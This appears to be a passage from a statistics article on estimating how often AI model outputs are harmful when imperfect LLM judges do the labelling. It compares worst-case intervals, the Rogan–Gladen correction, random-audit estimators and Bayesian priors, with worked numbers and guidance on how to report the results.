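| Model | Flag rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Interval for the toxic share |
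|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 15.1% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 13.7% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The intersection is GPT-4's interval, because GPT-4 has the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound of the three. Chen and colleagues also ran the linear program on the joint labels, with the error limits for all three models, and got the same interval to four decimal places. In this case, adding the other two judges to GPT-4 did not narrow the interval. Without GPT-4, the interval would have been wider, from 39.1% to 73.0%.

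The three models' errors were clearly correlated. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with about 4.5% if their errors had been independent. They also all wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, about 16 times the 0.27% expected from independent errors. A unanimous vote therefore did not prove that a response was toxic or non-toxic.

Chen and colleagues then asked what happens if an analyst has stored only the number of votes for each response, not which model cast them. The analyst knows only the models' average flag rate of 43.9%, and has to combine it with their average sensitivity of 60.1% and average false positive rate of 13.9%. The interval becomes 34.8% to 73.1%, almost twice as wide as before.

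| Labels stored | Measured error rates as limits | Width in points | Cautious limits | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's label | 49.7% to 70.7% | 20.9 | 46.8% to 74.4% | 27.7 |
| Number of votes | 34.8% to 73.1% | 38.3 | 30.8% to 78.8% | 48.0 |

The cautious limits are the six confidence limits from the previous section. They widen both intervals, but storing each model's label still gives a much narrower interval.

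However, this comparison overstates the loss from counting votes. The number of votes is a graded score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the count-based interval uses only its average. Chen and colleagues' method of taking the highest scores first also applies here. Only 18.5% of responses received all three votes and 29.5% received two, which is too few high scores to be consistent with a toxic share as low as 34.8%. The method raises the lower end to about 45.2% and leaves the upper end at 73.1%, for a width of about 28 points. With the cautious limits, the width is about 39 points instead of 48. Named labels are still better, but with measured error rates, more than half of the apparent loss came from ignoring the distribution of votes.

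The remaining loss occurs because a vote from GPT-4 is more informative than a vote from Claude-2. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo flagged 25.0% of the responses, and only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 flagged another 1.0%. A vote count treats these cases as the same because each has two votes.

A larger set of 28,194 responses from the same source had only vote counts. The average flag rate was 61.6%, slightly above the average sensitivity of 60.1%, so the interval was 55.4% to 100%. Taking the highest scores first can't bring the upper end below 100% here either. Labels for each model might have done so, and they would have taken almost no space to store.

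If a company runs several judges, each under several rewordings of the same instructions, Chen and colleagues advise keeping every judge's label for every rewording. When the rewordings are interchangeable, the company only needs to record how often each combination of judges flagged the output. Two reliable judges that both flag an output under four of five rewordings provide different evidence from one weak judge that flags it under all five, and the total vote count would hide much of that difference.

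## Choosing between an interval and a corrected point estimate

Much recent work on AI judges aims for a single corrected rate with a margin of error rather than a worst-case interval. Both are calculated from the flag rate, but the corrected rate also requires knowing how often the judge errs on the traffic in question, while the interval requires only limits on how often it errs.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

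If we know the false positive rate (fpr) and the sensitivity s exactly, the flag rate determines the harm rate:

π = (q − fpr)/(s − fpr)

This formula, used above for ranges of error rates, is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, a flag rate of 2% gives an estimated harm rate of (2 − 0.5)/(90 − 0.5), or 1.68%, which is about 335 harmful outputs.

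With limits of α = 1% and β = 20%, the identified set is 1.01% to 2.5%. The corrected estimate of 1.68% is one point in this set, and it assumes that the two measured error rates are the true ones. Any other pair of error rates within the limits also gives a point in the set.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and supply a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in the flag rate and both measured error rates. Suppose experts labelled outputs from an earlier release of the model, and the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 2,000 benign outputs and correctly flagged 180 of 200 harmful ones. The formula then gives a 95% interval of 1.22% to 2.07% for the harm rate. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, even though experts labelled ten times as many benign outputs as harmful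 ones.

We can also turn the same counts into worst-case limits, as in the section on sampling error. With a 2.5% chance of failure for each limit, α is 0.92%, β is 15.0%, and the harm rate is between 0.90% and 2.59%. This interval is twice as wide, partly because it assumes all the limits are at their worst at once. It also allows for a judge that never flags wrongly, although the experts found ten wrong flags. Using the counts to set minimum error rates too lowers the upper end to about 2.3%.

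Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, using 1,000 judged items and 200 expert labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended, at each of 21 true rates. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed the true rate, except at a few values.

They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. However, each trial randomly split one dataset into a part for measuring the judge's errors and a part for testing the correction, so the judge's error rates were about the same in both parts by design.

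### When the error rates do not carry over

The confidence interval covers only sampling error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can fail if response length, response style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two datasets. The table shows what the true harm rate would be if the judge's error rates on the new traffic differed from the measured 0.5% and 90%. The flag rate is 2% in every row.

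| False positive rate on the traffic | Sensitivity on the traffic | True harm rate | Inside 1.22% to 2.07%? | Inside 0.90% to 2.59%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 1.68% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 90% | 1.12% | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | 85% | 2.24% | No | Yes |
| 1.5% | 90% | 0.56% | No | No |

More labels from the earlier release would narrow the confidence interval around 1.68% but would not move the estimate closer to the true rate. The worst-case interval allows for some change in the judge's errors, but it also fails in the last row, where the false positive rate exceeds α.

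Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error that remains however much data we collect:

[π × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (change in false positive rate)] / (s − fpr)

The changes are measured from the validation set to the traffic, and s and fpr in the denominator are the measured rates. When harm is rare, π is small, so a change in sensitivity has little effect, while a change in the false positive rate has nearly its full effect. In the second row of the table, the false positive rate rises by 0.5 points and the estimate is 0.55 points too high.

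Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents. They gave it the exact average error rates from the calibration data, so all the remaining bias came from applying those rates to agents that behaved differently. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, and intervals meant to cover the truth 95% of the time covered it 1.6% of the time. The corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

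Real judges may change this much. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges of web-browsing agents. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the agents' runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. A judge tested mostly on short runs would therefore look much better than it is on long ones, although length itself may not have caused the drop.

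Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible values when calibration labels are missing for some kinds of output. In one of their examples, 20% of an agent's runs were of kinds for which nobody had measured the judge's errors. The worst-case range for the success rate was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

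### Labelling a random sample of the traffic

Experts can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of the traffic itself. The harm rate is π = q − F + M, where q, F and M are the shares of all outputs that the judge flags, wrongly flags and wrongly passes. We already know q, and we can estimate F and M directly from the sample. If the judge flags 2% of all outputs, and a random sample of 2,000 includes 16 wrong flags and 6 misses, the estimate is 2% − 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.5%, with a 95% margin of about 0.5 points either way. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

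*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction and with a more efficient estimate. For yes-or-no labels, the efficient estimate uses the earlier formula, precision × q + miss share × (1 − q), with the precision and miss share that the experts measure in the random sample. With the same 2,000 labels, this estimate reduces the margin from about 0.5 to about 0.4 points. In large samples, no standard estimator has a smaller variance than the efficient estimate, and the Rogan–Gladen correction has the largest variance of those compared.

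The difference was large in the paper's test on Chatbot Arena, which used 414 to 494 human choices between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the human choices served as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the efficient methods and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. Much of the Rogan–Gladen width comes from dividing by s − fpr, which was only 0.14 in three of the six pairings of judge and comparison. This problem would be much smaller for a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and rarely flags benign ones, because its s − fpr would be about 0.9.

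However, the efficient methods need labels from a random sample. Suppose a developer measures F and M on a test set that is half harmful, and the judge still has a 0.5% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity. F is then 0.25% and M is 5%. The estimated harm rate for the traffic is 2% − 0.25% + 5% = 6.75%, but the true rate is 1.68%. Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in simulations where the true rate differed between the two datasets. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained accurate because the error rates were the same in both.

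When a harm is rare, a random sample also contains few harmful outputs. At a harm rate of 1.5%, only about 30 of the 2,000 outputs would be harmful. Lee and colleagues ask whether the judge is worth using when experts could estimate the rate from their own labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to give a Rogan–Gladen estimate a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. By their criterion, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate would roughly halve the variance in our example, but the advantage would disappear at a false positive rate of about 1.2%.

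If experts can read enough randomly chosen traffic, an estimate from that sample is better than a worst-case interval from assumed limits. The estimate still assumes the experts are correct and applies only to the period they sampled. Ameur and colleagues also make a random audit their default. In their benchmark, the audit's largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points, and its intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

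### Using limits to steady an estimate

Limits on error rates can also constrain a point estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of judge labels. It uses maximum likelihood to find the harm rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that make the observed counts most probable. With few expert labels, the fitted error rates can be implausible, so the method restricts each to an interval estimated from the same labels.

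In tests against prediction-powered and efficient estimates, the restricted method reduced mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The reduction was up to about 9% on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, and around 9% on SafeRLHF, where the task was to estimate how often a model gave unsafe answers.

A second version groups the outputs into strata by how confident the judge is and fits separate error rates in each. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce. Because the errors are squared, a 9% reduction makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller.

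This method deliberately uses narrow, 75% credible intervals, so each has about a one in four chance of excluding the true error rate. For the counts of 10 in 2,000 and 20 in 200, using these intervals as worst-case limits would give a harm rate of about 1.4% to 1.9%. But if the two intervals are independent, there is about a 44% chance that at least one excludes the true error rate, which is far too high for a worst-case claim.

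Shen and colleagues can accept this chance because they aim to minimise average error. A slightly wrong limit adds bias, but the estimate may vary so much less that it is still closer to the truth on average. They prove that if the error rates are fixed at wrong values, the bias remains however large the sample becomes, so with enough labels the unrestricted method is better. When harms are rare, accuracy about the false positive rate matters most. At a harm rate of 1.68%, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false positive rate produces about 59 times as much bias as the same error in sensitivity.

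*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses limits in a similar way to make a statistical test more powerful, and warns that the test may raise too many false alarms if the judge's true error rates fall outside those limits. A reader can see what each limit contributes to a worst-case interval, because the limits determine its ends, but their contribution is harder to see when they affect a single estimate or a test result.

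### Priors on the error rates

A Bayesian analyst describes uncertainty about the error rates with a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Gelman and Carpenter argue for this approach partly because the Rogan–Gladen correction can give impossible estimates. If a judge flags 0.3% of outputs and its measured false positive rate is 0.5%, the corrected harm rate is −0.22%. A Bayesian estimate cannot be negative, and it reflects the uncertainty about all three rates.

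It also uses information that limits leave out. An analyst may accept that the false positive rate could be anywhere up to 1% but think that 0.3% is far more likely than 0.99%. Suppose the flag rate is exactly 2%, and before seeing it the analyst considered every false positive rate from 0 to 1%, every sensitivity from 80% to 100% and every harm rate equally likely. The median estimate of the harm rate is then 1.68%, with a 95% probability that the rate is between 1.12% and 2.32%. The worst-case interval for the same limits, 1.01% to 2.5%, is somewhat wider and comes without probabilities.

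The usual reply is that these probabilities come from the prior, and judging more outputs will never correct them. Suppose two analysts agree that sensitivity is between 80% and 85%. One believes the false positive rate is between 0.75% and 1%, which puts the harm rate between 1.19% and 1.58%. The other believes it is at most 0.25%, which puts the harm rate between 2.06% and 2.5%. Both views fit a flag rate of 2% exactly, so the analysts could still disagree however many more outputs they judged.

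*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) states that data cannot provide any information within the identified set. With more data, probability concentrates around that set, but the prior still determines how it is spread inside. One response is to apply Bayesian methods to the set itself. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) suggests describing uncertainty about the set first and only then adding a prior for the value within it. A reader who rejects that prior can still use the description of the set.

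Gelman and Carpenter answer that any reasonable analysis depends on prior information, whether stated or not. This is fair, since choosing α = 1% is also a prior judgement, and a strict one that treats 0.99% as possible and 1.01% as impossible. Expert labels can correct a prior if they come from the relevant traffic. Gelman and Carpenter's argument is strongest when the labels come from other traffic, because those labels can't show how much the judge's errors have changed. A Bayesian estimate is then still useful to someone who has to act on a single probability, if readers can see how it changes under other reasonable priors.

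### Whether worst-case intervals are too wide to use

The most common practical complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested calculating the largest error that missing survey answers could cause. According to Manski, Cochran played the idea down in a 1977 textbook because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

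Manski replies that a wide interval is a finding. If credible assumptions leave a large range, researchers should report it instead of adding assumptions until the range is small enough to publish. He calls the temptation to add them "the lure of incredible certitude". He also criticises "wishful extrapolation", which is extrapolation that relies on untenable assumptions. Applying a judge's error rates from an old test set to new traffic can be an example. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, he concludes that the reasons people give for reporting single numbers without their uncertainty have appeal at most in limited contexts.

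Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. If a company will delay a release when the harm rate exceeds 3%, an interval of 1.01% to 2.5% is narrow enough, because all of it is below the threshold. If the threshold is 2%, the interval is too wide, because the harm rate could be on either side. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 1.68% is below 2% only because of the assumed error rates. With the same sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate below about 0.2% would put the harm rate above 2%.

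Manski also argues that people can make reasonable decisions without settling on one value. His preferred rule, minimax regret, is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best action in hindsight. Suppose a new safeguard is worth its cost only if the harm rate is above 2%, and the regret from a wrong decision equals the harm rate's distance from 2%. The maximum regret from adding the safeguard is 0.99 points, if the harm rate is 1.01%. The maximum from leaving it out is 0.5 points, if the rate is 2.5%, so a company following the rule would leave it out. If the company considers each point of preventable harm three times as bad as a point of wasted cost, the second regret becomes 1.5 and the company would add the safeguard.

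Some intervals, such as 0 to 98%, are too wide to guide a decision, and analysts who could have collected better data shouldn't defend them as honest. But a point estimate based on the same data plus an unsupported assumption is no more informative about the harm rate.

### What to report and how to read it

A report should give the flag rate, each limit and where it came from, both ends of the interval, and what would move them. For the example with labels from an earlier release, these are:

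| Item | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2%: 400 of 20,000 randomly sampled outputs, with none left unjudged |
| False positive limit | 0.92%: 10 wrong flags on 2,000 benign outputs of the earlier release |
| False negative limit | 15.0%: 20 misses on 200 harmful outputs of the earlier release |
| Harm rate | 0.90% to 2.59%, including sampling error |
| What would move the lower end | A false positive limit of 1.5% would reduce it to 0.32% |
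| What would move the upper end | A false negative limit of 30% would raise it to 3.15% |
| Corrected estimate | 1.68% (1.22% to 2.07%), if the earlier error rates still hold |

Giving the corrected estimate beside the interval shows readers how much of the estimate's precision comes from the assumption in the last row. The report should also state whether the judge helped select the 200 harmful outputs, because its involvement would make β too low.

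The midpoint of an interval changes with the assumed limit on the judge's errors, though readers often treat it as an estimate of the harm rate. The midpoint of 1.01% to 2.5% is about 1.76%. If the analyst becomes less sure of the judge and raises β from 20% to 50%, the upper end rises to 4% and the midpoint to 2.5%, although nobody has found any more harm. Midpoints can also misrank agents. In 1,000 simulations in which Ameur and colleagues shifted the centres of the agents' intervals by 2.5 percentage points in alternating directions, ranking by midpoint never gave the correct order. Ranking one agent above another only when their intervals did not overlap produced no false rankings.

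The bounds show which harm rates are possible, but not how likely each one is. Any probability that the rate is above 2% therefore rests on assumptions that the bounds don't support. If every rate from 1.01% to 2.5% were equally likely, the probability would be 34%. The Bayesian analyst above, who started with evenly spread beliefs about the error rates, would put it at 21%.

The harm rate can be higher than the flag rate. At a flag rate of 2%, the harm rate could be 10% if the judge misses 80% of harmful outputs. For the same reason, the flag rate may fall only because the judge has started to miss more harmful outputs.
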